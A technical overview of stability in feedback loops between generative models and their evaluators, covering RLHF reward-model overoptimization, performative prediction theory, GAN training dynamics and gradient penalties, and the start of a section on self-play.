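# Stability of feedback loops between generative models and their evaluators

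## How the loop works and what counts as stable

Developers usually improve a generative model by having its outputs, such as text or images, scored and then changing the model so that the scores go up. The scorer may be another model, a ranking system or a group of people. Often the scorer changes too. Developers retrain a scoring model on the latest outputs, and people who read a lot of machine-written prose come to like its habits or tire of them. The generative model and the scorer then each adapt to changes they helped cause in the other. Some of these feedback loops settle, though possibly in a bad state, while others swing back and forth or move to an extreme.

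The generator produces outputs and adapts to score better. It can be a model, or a person such as an author or video creator, working with or without a model's help. The evaluator scores, ranks or chooses among the outputs. It can be a model trained for the purpose, a language model prompted to grade (an LLM judge), a ranking system, or people. In generative adversarial networks, an early family of image models, the evaluator is a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

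A loop needs influence in both directions. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that keep improving after deployment, uses the word "co-evolution" only where at least two units change and each keeps reshaping how the other changes. Exchanging messages is not enough. Optimization against a fixed scorer doesn't qualify either, because only the generator changes. That setup can go wrong in a different, simpler way, described below.

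### Equilibrium, cycle, collapse and drift

An equilibrium is a state in which neither the generative model nor the evaluator changes under its own update rule. It is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. We don't expect to find a feedback loop at an unstable equilibrium, just as we don't expect to find a pencil balanced on its point.

In a cycle, the loop moves around an equilibrium without settling on it. For example, writers overuse a phrase until readers tire of it, then drop it, and after a while it sounds fresh again. In collapse, the generator concentrates on one or a few outputs. In drift, the evaluator's standard moves away from where it began, or away from true quality, which is the property the evaluator is meant to measure, as judged by something outside the loop. An anchor is anything outside the loop that pulls the generator or evaluator back, such as real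 data, fresh human labels, or a fixed copy of an earlier model.

These conditions can overlap. A generator that has collapsed onto one output may be at a stable equilibrium, and an evaluator can drift a long way and then stop. Stability describes how the loop changes over time and doesn't indicate whether the outputs are good.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Much of the data behind evaluators comes as pairwise comparisons: a rater sees two outputs and picks one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each output y a score s(y) and sets the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at

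P(y beats y′) = e^s(y) / (e^s(y) + e^s(y′)).

The probability that y wins depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, y wins half the time. If y's score is higher by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. A reward model is trained on comparisons to output s(y), usually by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

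Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling outputs, rating them with the reward model and reinforcing those that rate well. RLHF is now one part of a larger process in which developers also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that program stays fixed as the model changes.

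Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs. To stop the policy from wandering, developers subtract a penalty for its distance from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. The policy then maximizes

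average score − τ × KL(policy from reference),

where τ sets the strength of the pull. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes, this problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(s(y)/τ) and rescales. Suppose that two outputs are equally likely under the reference and their scores differ by 1. With τ = 1 the better one gets 73% of the probability. With τ = 0.1 it beats the other by about 22,000 to one. So a modest preference and a weak anchor are enough to produce collapse, without any error in the scores.

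Bradley–Terry scores lie on a single line, so they cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that researchers have observed such circular preferences in human data. A reward model fitted to them will depend on which pairs are in the training set.

### When the scorer stays fixed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the one-way case fails. Researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a "proxy" reward model on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved and raised the proxy score reachable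 at a given divergence, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence.

How much optimization is too much depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. The fit was close (R² of 97% to 99%), and they proved matching bounds in a simplified model. Because of the logarithm, adding labels increases the achievable gain only slowly. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence and roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so a thousand comparisons would have to become a trillion.

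A developer with a fixed scorer therefore has to decide when to stop training the generator. The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model on outputs sampled from the current generator (on-policy data), so that it learns about the kinds of output it has been scoring wrongly. This retraining closes the feedback loop between the two models, but it does not always help.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give an example where the two-way loop converges to a poor result even though every label is correct. Outputs are points in space, and true utility peaks at one target point and falls off with distance. The reward model is linear, so it can be pictured as an arrow, with outputs further along the arrow's direction scoring higher. In each round, the generator picks the output with the highest score after subtracting a penalty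 for distance from the origin. That output always lies on the arrow's own line. Raters then report its true utility, and the reward model takes a training step on that one data point. Because the point is on the line, the step can lengthen or shorten the arrow but not turn it. The generator's outputs therefore stay on the line set by random initialization, which almost surely misses the target.

Under the paper's conditions (small training steps, and a reward model that starts by underrating the outputs near the best point on the line), the outputs move steadily outward, pass that point and come to rest beyond it. True utility ends below the best value on the line, which is itself below the best value overall. In the version without weight decay (a routine shrinking of parameters), the reward model's score for the current output at the resting point exactly equals that output's true utility.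 An auditor who compared scores with fresh human labels on current outputs would therefore find no error, even though the reward model's scores are still wrong for outputs that the generator no longer produces.

A nudge along the line dies out, so the equilibrium is stable in that direction. A nudge off the line moves the loop to a neighbouring line with the same defect. The example is very small, and a reward model with more capacity would have more ways to correct itself. Gauthier and colleagues similarly found, in experiments with small neural networks, that failure was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true utility.

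### Who moves first

Game theory has two notions of equilibrium for a pair of adapting sides. In games with simultaneous moves, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose at random with equal odds, which is also the natural answer to circular preferences. A Stackelberg equilibrium applies when one player moves first. This leader commits to a move, anticipating that the follower will make the best response to it.

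*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the relative speed of the two sides in a loop determines which one leads. The faster side can reach its best response between two moves of the slower side, so the slower side is in effect the leader. If an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers revise their messages weekly, the spammers lead, so they care about how a message will fare against the filter that exists after they send it. Ride-hailing drivers have used the same logic by signing off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage, and coming back at the higher fare.

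Zrnic and colleagues prove that when one side updates sufficiently faster than the other, simple learning rules converge to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. In one standard setting, logistic regression with applicants who adjust their features, both sides do better when the applicants lead. Besides keeping an evaluator up to date, more frequent retraining can therefore change which equilibrium the loop approaches.

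In iterated RLHF, the policy is the natural leader and the reward model is the follower, because the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs. Standard training algorithms nevertheless update the policy as though the reward model were fixed, so they ignore how the reward model will change in response.

### A loop in two variables

A toy example, invented here for illustration and not fitted to any data, shows how the same pair of sides can settle, run away or spiral. Let g be the generator's use of some style, say bulleted lists, and let r be the raters' taste for it, both measured from their equilibrium values. In each round

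g′ = (1 − k)g + a·r
r′ = (1 − k)r + b·g.

The number a measures how strongly the generator responds to taste, and b measures how taste responds to exposure. An anchor removes a fraction k of each side's deviation per round. The generator's anchor might be a KL penalty, and the raters' might be a written guideline with old examples to compare against.

The eigenvalues of this pair of equations, 1 − k ± √(ab), are the factors by which deviations grow or shrink each round. If both are smaller than 1 in size, every small disturbance dies out. If ab is negative, the eigenvalues are complex, so deviations rotate as well as grow or shrink, and the size (modulus) of each eigenvalue is √((1 − k)² + |ab|).

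| Raters' response to exposure | a | b | k | Largest factor per round | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Come to like the style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Runaway |
| Come to like the style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Settles |
| Tire of the style | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.02 | Outward spiral |
| Tire of the style | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.92 | Inward spiral |

With k = 0.1 the loop runs away, but anyone who measured only the first three rounds would report that it was converging. Starting from g = 1 and r = 0, use of the style falls to 0.90, 0.85 and then 0.84. It rises in the fourth round and reaches 1.31 after ten. Use falls at first because taste starts at zero and takes a few rounds to catch up, after which each raises the other.

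When raters tire of what they see, the signs differ and the loop oscillates. Without an anchor, each oscillation takes about 32 rounds and is nearly twice as wide as the last. With an anchor of 0.1, each is about a tenth as wide as the last. Raters' boredom also helps restrain the loop, so a k just over 0.02 is enough to stabilize it, whereas k must exceed 0.2 when raters come to like the style.

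If b is zero, the raters act as a fixed scorer. The product ab is then zero, so both factors equal 1 − k, and any anchor, however weak, brings the generator back. In this model, the loop can run away or spiral only if the generator and the raters both respond to each other.

The equations are linear, so they describe only small deviations from equilibrium. In practice, a style cannot appear in more than 100% of outputs, so a runaway ends in saturation, which means collapse for the generator and drift for the raters. An outward spiral may level off into a lasting cycle. A real anchor also pulls towards its own position, so it shifts the equilibrium as well as steadying it. The equations cannot determine whether the equilibrium, which they label zero, is a good amount of bulleted lists.

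### Performative prediction

Unlike the toy loop, most real loops have unknown update rules. The most developed theory for that situation is performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced this theory in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that the effect does not require manipulation. A navigation system that names the fastest road home from a concert can jam that road even though no driver meant to deceive it.

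The central object is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. If the evaluator is a platform's predictor of watch time, for example, θ is the predictor's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of what creators upload and viewers watch in response.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data it brings about, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data it brings about itself. Neither property implies the other. A performatively stable model is an equilibrium in the terms used above, but the loop may not return to it after a disturbance.

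Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose chance of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where x is a visible feature equal to +1 or −1, θ is the strength of the model's forecast 1/2 + θx, and ε is the forecast's influence on the coin. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the right answer without that influence would be θ = 0.2. Retraining from there gives 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast is exactly correct. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33. The forecast is wrong there, but its squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a stronger forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" here means the lowest loss for the predictor, which may or may not be good for anyone else.

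The main theorem says when repeated retraining converges. It needs three quantities. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move per unit of change in the model, with distance between distributions measured as the least work needed to shift one pile of probability into the shape of the other. The smoothness β bounds how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, that is, how firmly a given dataset pins down the best model. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

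ε < γ/β.

If the model moves by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. The slope of the expected loss then changes by at most βεd, and because the loss curves upward at rate γ or more, its lowest point shifts by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between models from any two starting points by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the gap shrinks to zero over repeated rounds, and the equilibrium is stable in the full sense from any starting point. The equilibrium also lies within 2Lε/γ of the optimum, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data.

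Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. In their simplest case, which violates the bound on sensitivity, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Jumps like this are common in practice because people act on thresholds, such as when a school intervenes because a pupil's predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

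Data from a source that the model does not affect act as an anchor and loosen the condition. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share α of the data come from such a source. The condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so if half the data come from outside, it allows twice the sensitivity. However, the outside source may change, in which case the equilibrium moves with it and retraining has to track it.

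*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) goes further and allows feedback of any strength. In the simplest version, a video's expected watch time is q + c·f, where q reflects the video itself and c·f is the effect of the platform's own prediction f, since the platform promotes what it predicts people will watch. If the platform adds a penalty δ on large predictions, each retraining replaces f with f′ = (q + c·f)/(1 + δ). Unless it starts at the fixed point q/(1 + δ − c), retraining converges to it if and only if |c| < 1 + δ. If c is the same for every video, the fixed point ranks videos by q, even when the platform's influence is many times larger than q.

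Hardt's formula also covers cases where the feedback c differs from item to item, and the ranking can then be wrong. With δ = 2, a video with q = 1 and no boost from promotion (c = 0) settles at a score of 0.33, while one with q = 0.5 and c = 2 settles at 0.5, so the loop is stable but ranks the worse video higher.

### Stability by averaging

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is even slightly above the threshold of 1. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient method.

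*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the single model with a mixture, in which the deployer draws a model at random from a collection for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had lower loss on the data that the mixture produced. The paper's theorem applies to no-regret algorithms, which are learning rules whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If such an algorithm runs for T rounds, an equal mixture of all T models is stable up to an error equal to the total regret divided by T. Ordinary gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex, and so is retraining on all past data when the loss is strongly convex.

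The result places no condition on the distribution map, because no-regret guarantees already hold against an adversary who picks each round's data after seeing the model. A population that reacts to the model can't be worse than such an adversary. In the 1, 0, 1, 0 example, retraining on the whole history instead of only the last round brings the models closer and closer to 1/2, which is also the optimum.

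The theorem extends to several learners who share one environment. The earlier condition for this setting was that the squares of the learners' individual factors εβ/γ sum to less than 1, so nine learners with factors of only 0.4 each would violate it. Farina and Perdomo require only that every learner has low regret.

Each round requires deploying a model, and the method needs many rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments to about d·log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters. It also shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the mixture its method finds is a single stable model. That number of deployments is practical for a credit score with twenty inputs but not for a neural network with billions of parameters, where the convexity that these algorithms rely on also fails.

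The guarantee is also weaker than the word "stable" suggests, because it covers only the average over the run, and the individual models may keep changing. It also compares the mixture with other models only on data that the mixture produced. Another model, if deployed, would have produced different data and might have done far better on them. In the worst cases that Farina and Perdomo cite from earlier work, the stable solutions have the highest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

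## Generative adversarial networks: a generator trained against a discriminator

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a good first case because both sides are neural networks and a single formula drives both sets of updates. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced them in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator G turns random noise z into an output G(z), such as an image. The evaluator is a discriminator D, which takes an image x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. The objective is

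V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise.

Updates to the discriminator raise V, and updates to the generator lower it. V rises when the discriminator gives real images probabilities near 1 and generated ones probabilities near 0. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing images the discriminator rates as probably real. Training alternates between k gradient steps on the discriminator and one on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1 because it required the least computation.

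### The ideal equilibrium

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator follows from a calculation at each image separately. If x has probability density p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) under the generator, it contributes p_data(x)·log D(x) + p_g(x)·log(1 − D(x)) to V. That expression is largest at

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

The best discriminator, D*, assigns a 1/3 probability of being real to an image that the generator produces twice as often as it occurs in the data, and 2/3 to one that the generator produces half as often. The generator can lower the objective V by moving probability from the first image to the second. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions, a measure of their difference that is zero only when they are equal. The best generator therefore reproduces the data distribution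 exactly, and D* then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this equilibrium under two strong conditions. The discriminator must reach its optimum before every generator step, and the generator's distribution must be free to change in any direction. In practice, training the discriminator to its optimum takes too much computation and overfits a finite dataset. The generator's distribution can change only through its network's weights, and the convexity that the proof relies on does not hold for those weights.

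Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says GAN training is more naturally described as a game than as an optimization problem, because each network's loss depends on the other network's parameters, which it doesn't control. The solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium rather than a minimum. In ordinary minimization, a small enough gradient step always lowers the loss. In a game, one player's step can undo the other's, so there may be no single quantity that falls throughout training.

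### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to one parameter for the generator and one for the discriminator. In their "Dirac-GAN", every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives an input x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely to be generated", the opposite sign convention from D above. Apart from a constant, the objective is f(ψθ), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^−t) is the logistic loss of the original GAN. Training adjusts ψ to raise this objective and θ to lower it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator's output matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

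With infinitely small gradient steps, the two parameters move according to

dθ/dt = −f′(θψ)·ψ
dψ/dt = f′(θψ)·θ.

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The output is too high, so ψ rises, and a positive ψ pushes θ down. When θ reaches 0, the generator is exactly right, but ψ is at its largest and its update is zero. The discriminator therefore does not flatten, and θ overshoots and becomes negative. ψ starts to fall only after that, and the same process then repeats with the signs reversed.

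Near the equilibrium, f′ is close to f′(0) = 1/2, and the equations become linear with the matrix

[ 0  −1/2 ]
[ 1/2  0 ].

Its eigenvalues satisfy λ² = −1/4, so λ = ±i/2. In continuous time, the real part of an eigenvalue gives growth or decay and the imaginary part gives rotation. Here the real part is zero, so the linear equations give pure rotation. The full equations also give rotation. Under them, the rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ·(−f′ψ) + 2ψ·(f′θ) = 0, so from any starting point, the two parameters circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

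Actual training takes steps of finite size h. If the generator and discriminator update at once, the cross terms cancel again, and each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h²f′². Near the equilibrium with h = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.0025, or about 1.00125, per step. Each step runs along a tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside the circle. This is the outward spiral of the two-variable loop described earlier, with no anchor and ab = −h²/4.

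The distance grows 17% with each lap of about 126 steps and doubles in about 555 steps. Halving the step size cuts the growth per lap to about 8% but doesn't eliminate it. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, calls the gap between finite steps and the continuous path "discretisation drift" and uses it to explain instabilities in two-player games more generally.

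If the generator and discriminator take turns, the discriminator's step uses the generator's new position. The matrix for a full round then has determinant 1. For any step size below 4, its eigenvalues are complex conjugates whose product is 1, so each has absolute value 1. To first order, the distance from equilibrium neither grows nor shrinks, and in simulations Mescheder and colleagues found lasting cycles with no sign of convergence. Giving the discriminator several steps per round doesn't help, because the determinant is still 1.

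Image models can have the same problem as the Dirac-GAN, even though a single point at zero is a very unusual dataset. An earlier proof by Nagarajan and Kolter shows that GAN training converges near the equilibrium, for small learning rates, when the data have a density across the whole space. Natural images are closer to the Dirac case. Most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything, so real images lie on or near a thin surface within the space of all pixel arrangements. The data constrain the discriminator's scores on that surface, but not how steeply the scores change as one moves off it. A leftover slope in that direction pushes a correct generator away from the data, just as ψ does in the Dirac-GAN. If the data lie close to a surface but not exactly on it, the eigenvalues are close to the imaginary axis, and convergence may require extremely small steps.

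### Flattening the discriminator

A gradient penalty supplies the missing force on the discriminator. It subtracts from the discriminator's objective γ/2 times the average squared slope of its score, measured with respect to the image. Mescheder and colleagues call the penalty R1 when it uses slopes at real images and R2 when it uses slopes at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both reduce to γψ²/2. They add −γψ to the discriminator's update, and the eigenvalues become

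λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

For any positive γ, both real parts are negative, so the parameters converge to the equilibrium, with or without oscillating, if the steps are small enough. The table shows the effect of different penalties when the generator and discriminator update simultaneously with h = 0.1.

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Largest factor per step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ±0.5i | 1.00125 | Outward spiral |
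| 0.025 | −0.0125 ± 0.5i | 1 | Circles |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | 0.991 | Inward spiral |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 0.95 | Direct approach |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | 0.995 | Slow approach |

With γ = 0.2, each lap ends at about a third of its starting distance from the equilibrium. The rotation disappears at γ = 1. A much stronger penalty slows convergence again, because it keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets little information about which way to move.

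The penalty acts as an anchor, and applying it to the discriminator alone is enough. It doesn't move the equilibrium, because the discriminator is already flat there. A penalty that pulls the slope towards a nonzero value can fail. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, penalizes the discriminator when its slope differs from a positive target, usually 1. The discriminator therefore keeps pushing the generator after it has reached the data, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that the method does not converge on the Dirac-GAN when the step size is fixed. Researchers have still used WGAN-GP successfully on images, so a method that fails on the Dirac-GAN can be useful in practice.

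For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with R1 or R2 converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. They assume that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data. The proof does not cover training from a random start.

In their experiments on two-dimensional toy datasets, training with a penalty did only slightly better than training without one. But on the thousand classes of ImageNet and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, training without a penalty soon collapsed, while training with the R1 penalty remained stable.

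### Letting the discriminator learn faster

Another approach is to give the two networks different learning rates. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) argue in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that if the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay close to its best response. A generator that changes too fast keeps moving the discriminator into new regions before using what the discriminator learned in the old ones. In the terms used earlier, the slower generator is the leader and the discriminator is the follower.

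Heusel and colleagues prove convergence to a local Nash equilibrium when both learning rates shrink over time and the generator's becomes vanishingly small relative to the discriminator's. The proof also assumes that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a best response that varies smoothly with the generator. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because, whenever θ is not zero, a steeper discriminator is always better, so no best response exists. Multiplying the discriminator's learning rate by τ changes the eigenvalues from ±i/2 to ±i√τ/2, so training only cycles faster.

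In practice, developers use a fixed ratio of learning rates, not one that grows without limit. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, determine when a finite ratio is enough for convergence. A strict local minmax point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium where the discriminator is at a strict local maximum of the objective given the generator, and the generator is at a strict local minimum once the discriminator's best response is taken into account.

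One half of an example from their paper shows why the ratio matters. (They use two parameters per side, which split into two separate games.) Let the generator choose x to lower, and the discriminator choose y to raise,

−x²/2 − xy − y²/4.

The discriminator's best response to x is y = −2x. Substituting this into the objective gives x²/2, so x = 0 is the generator's best choice if the discriminator responds fully. But if y stays at 0, the objective is −x²/2, and the generator gains by moving away. The point is stable only if the discriminator responds quickly enough to cancel that gain. The gradient equations are dx/dt = x + y and dy/dt = τ(−x − y/2), where τ is the ratio of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's. The eigenvalues have sum 1 − τ/2 and product τ/2, so both have negative real parts exactly when τ > 2. The loop spirals outwards when the learning rates are equal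 (τ = 1) and inwards when the discriminator is three times as fast (τ = 3).

Fiez and Ratliff prove that, for smooth objectives and points where the relevant curvatures are not zero, every strict local minmax point is stable once the ratio of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's exceeds a finite threshold. No other kind of point remains stable at all large ratios. Some points that attract training at equal learning rates are not equilibria of the game, and they become unstable once the ratio is large enough.

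The theorem doesn't cover the unpenalized Dirac-GAN, because at θ = 0 its objective is flat in ψ and the discriminator isn't at a strict maximum. A gradient penalty adds the missing curvature. Near the equilibrium, the discriminator's best response becomes about θ/(2γ), and the objective under that response rises by about θ²/(8γ), so it has a strict minimum at θ = 0. Fiez and Ratliff show that, for GANs meeting conditions like those of Mescheder and colleagues, the penalized equilibrium is then stable at every ratio of learning rates, though the ratio still affects how fast training converges.

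These results are also local, so they don't rule out cycles further from the equilibrium. A discriminator that learns too fast can also leave the generator with almost no gradient, because log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes with the image when the discriminator rejects every generated image with near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted this problem early in training, and suggested having the generator maximize log D(G(z)) instead. This keeps the same equilibrium but gives larger gradients when the generator is poor.

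### Mode dropping

Even when GAN training settles and the generated images look excellent, the generator can leave out part of the data. The distinct clusters in a dataset, such as the different digits in a set of handwritten numbers, are called its modes. In mode dropping, the generator omits some modes. In the extreme case, mode collapse, it produces nearly the same image whatever the input noise.

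One cause of mode collapse is a discriminator that lags behind the generator. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its probability on whichever image scores highest, as a policy does against a fixed reward model with no penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014 and advised against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

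The standard objective can also reduce variety, as Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* This objective scores real and generated images separately, so a single boundary may be enough to split the two groups. The generator can then improve its score by moving every image just across the nearest part of that boundary, without spreading the images over the data. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that the standard objective has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind. Eliminating the rotation therefore doesn't guarantee variety, since the loop may settle in one of these minima.

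### A simpler GAN in 2025

Huang and colleagues set out to address both failures in the training objective itself, replacing the collection of tricks that GAN developers had built up. They start from an existing "relativistic" loss, which pairs each generated image with a real one and depends only on the difference between their scores:

average of f(D(G(z)) − D(x)).

Because the discriminator compares each generated image with an individual real image, it has to maintain a boundary near every real image, including those in modes the generator has missed. Sun and colleagues proved that this objective has no local minima corresponding to dropped modes.

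A good loss landscape doesn't ensure that gradient steps reach its minimum. In the Dirac-GAN, the real data point is 0 and its score is ψ·0 = 0, so the difference between the scores is just ψθ. The relativistic objective is therefore f(ψθ), which differs from the earlier objective only by a constant. The gradients are identical, so the parameters still circle the equilibrium. For this reason, Huang and colleagues add gradient penalties and prove that either R1 or R2 gives convergence near the equilibrium.

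They then tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, a dataset of images that each stack three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common modes. They used a separate digit classifier to count how many of these modes the generator produced.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes found (of 1,000) | KL divergence from uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Standard | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
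| Relativistic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Standard | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

In this experiment, the penalties determined whether training was stable, and the loss determined how much of the data the generator covered. R1 alone did not stabilize training, which shows the limits of the local theorems that imply it should. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so flattening the discriminator at real images has little effect on its slope at generated ones. In the failed runs that slope exploded, and varying γ from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent it.

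A stable loss let Huang and colleagues strip down StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020, and rebuild it with newer network designs. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. FID compares the statistics of features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. In short training runs on faces at 256 × 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52. Removing its special features raised this to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and the new network design lowered it further to 7.05. Most of the recovery therefore came from the network. The loss mainly helped by making training stable enough to change the network without those special features.

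The resulting model, R3GAN, reached the following FIDs after full training. The table excludes GANs whose discriminators use a pre-trained classifier. R3GAN and the earlier GANs generate an image in one pass through the network, while diffusion models refine an image from noise over many passes.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Best earlier GAN compared | Best diffusion model compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
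| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200 passes) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 (35 passes) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 (79 passes) |

On StackedMNIST, the final model again found all 1,000 modes, with a KL divergence of 0.029, whereas StyleGAN2 found 940. Huang and colleagues also report recall, which estimates how much of the variety in the real data the generator covers. On ImageNet, the model's recall was 0.59, above the 0.48 of BigGAN-deep, an earlier GAN, but slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. They did not test the model on higher-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

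GANs with pre-trained discriminators score even better on FID. StyleGAN-XL, for instance, reaches 1.52 on ImageNet at 64 × 64. Its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet, and FID relies on such a classifier too. The generator therefore learns to match features that FID measures, which makes the metric only partly independent of training. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage in FID did not show up when people judged the images. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a better FID (1.85) than R3GAN but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57).

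### Real data as an anchor

Cycles also occur in preference training of language models, and some self-rewarding systems also update the generator and judge at different speeds, though in those systems the judge updates more slowly. The role of real data carries over much less well. In a GAN, every discriminator update includes fresh samples of what the generator should produce. Even the unstable Dirac-GAN circles around the true data, because the data fix the centre of the circle.

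Real data also cover regions where the generator produces no samples, so the discriminator can still learn that a missing mode is real. A reward model retrained only on the current policy's outputs has no data from outside them. In the linear example from Gauthier and colleagues, correct labels on those outputs still left the loop at the wrong point. Most evaluators of language models compare generated answers with each other or grade them against written criteria, usually without a large collection of ideal answers to sample from at each step.

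The GAN objective is optimal when the generator matches the whole data distribution, so a generator that drops a mode is further from the optimum. Reward maximization has no target distribution, so any variety in the outputs has to come from the KL penalty or from ties between scores.

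## Self-play on human preferences

In self-play, a language model competes against itself. Developers sample several answers to a prompt from the current language model, sometimes with answers from an earlier copy, and find out which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to make the preferred answers more likely. The judgments often come from a preference model, which predicts how often people would choose one answer over another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes fitting the preference model first and then training the language model against it.

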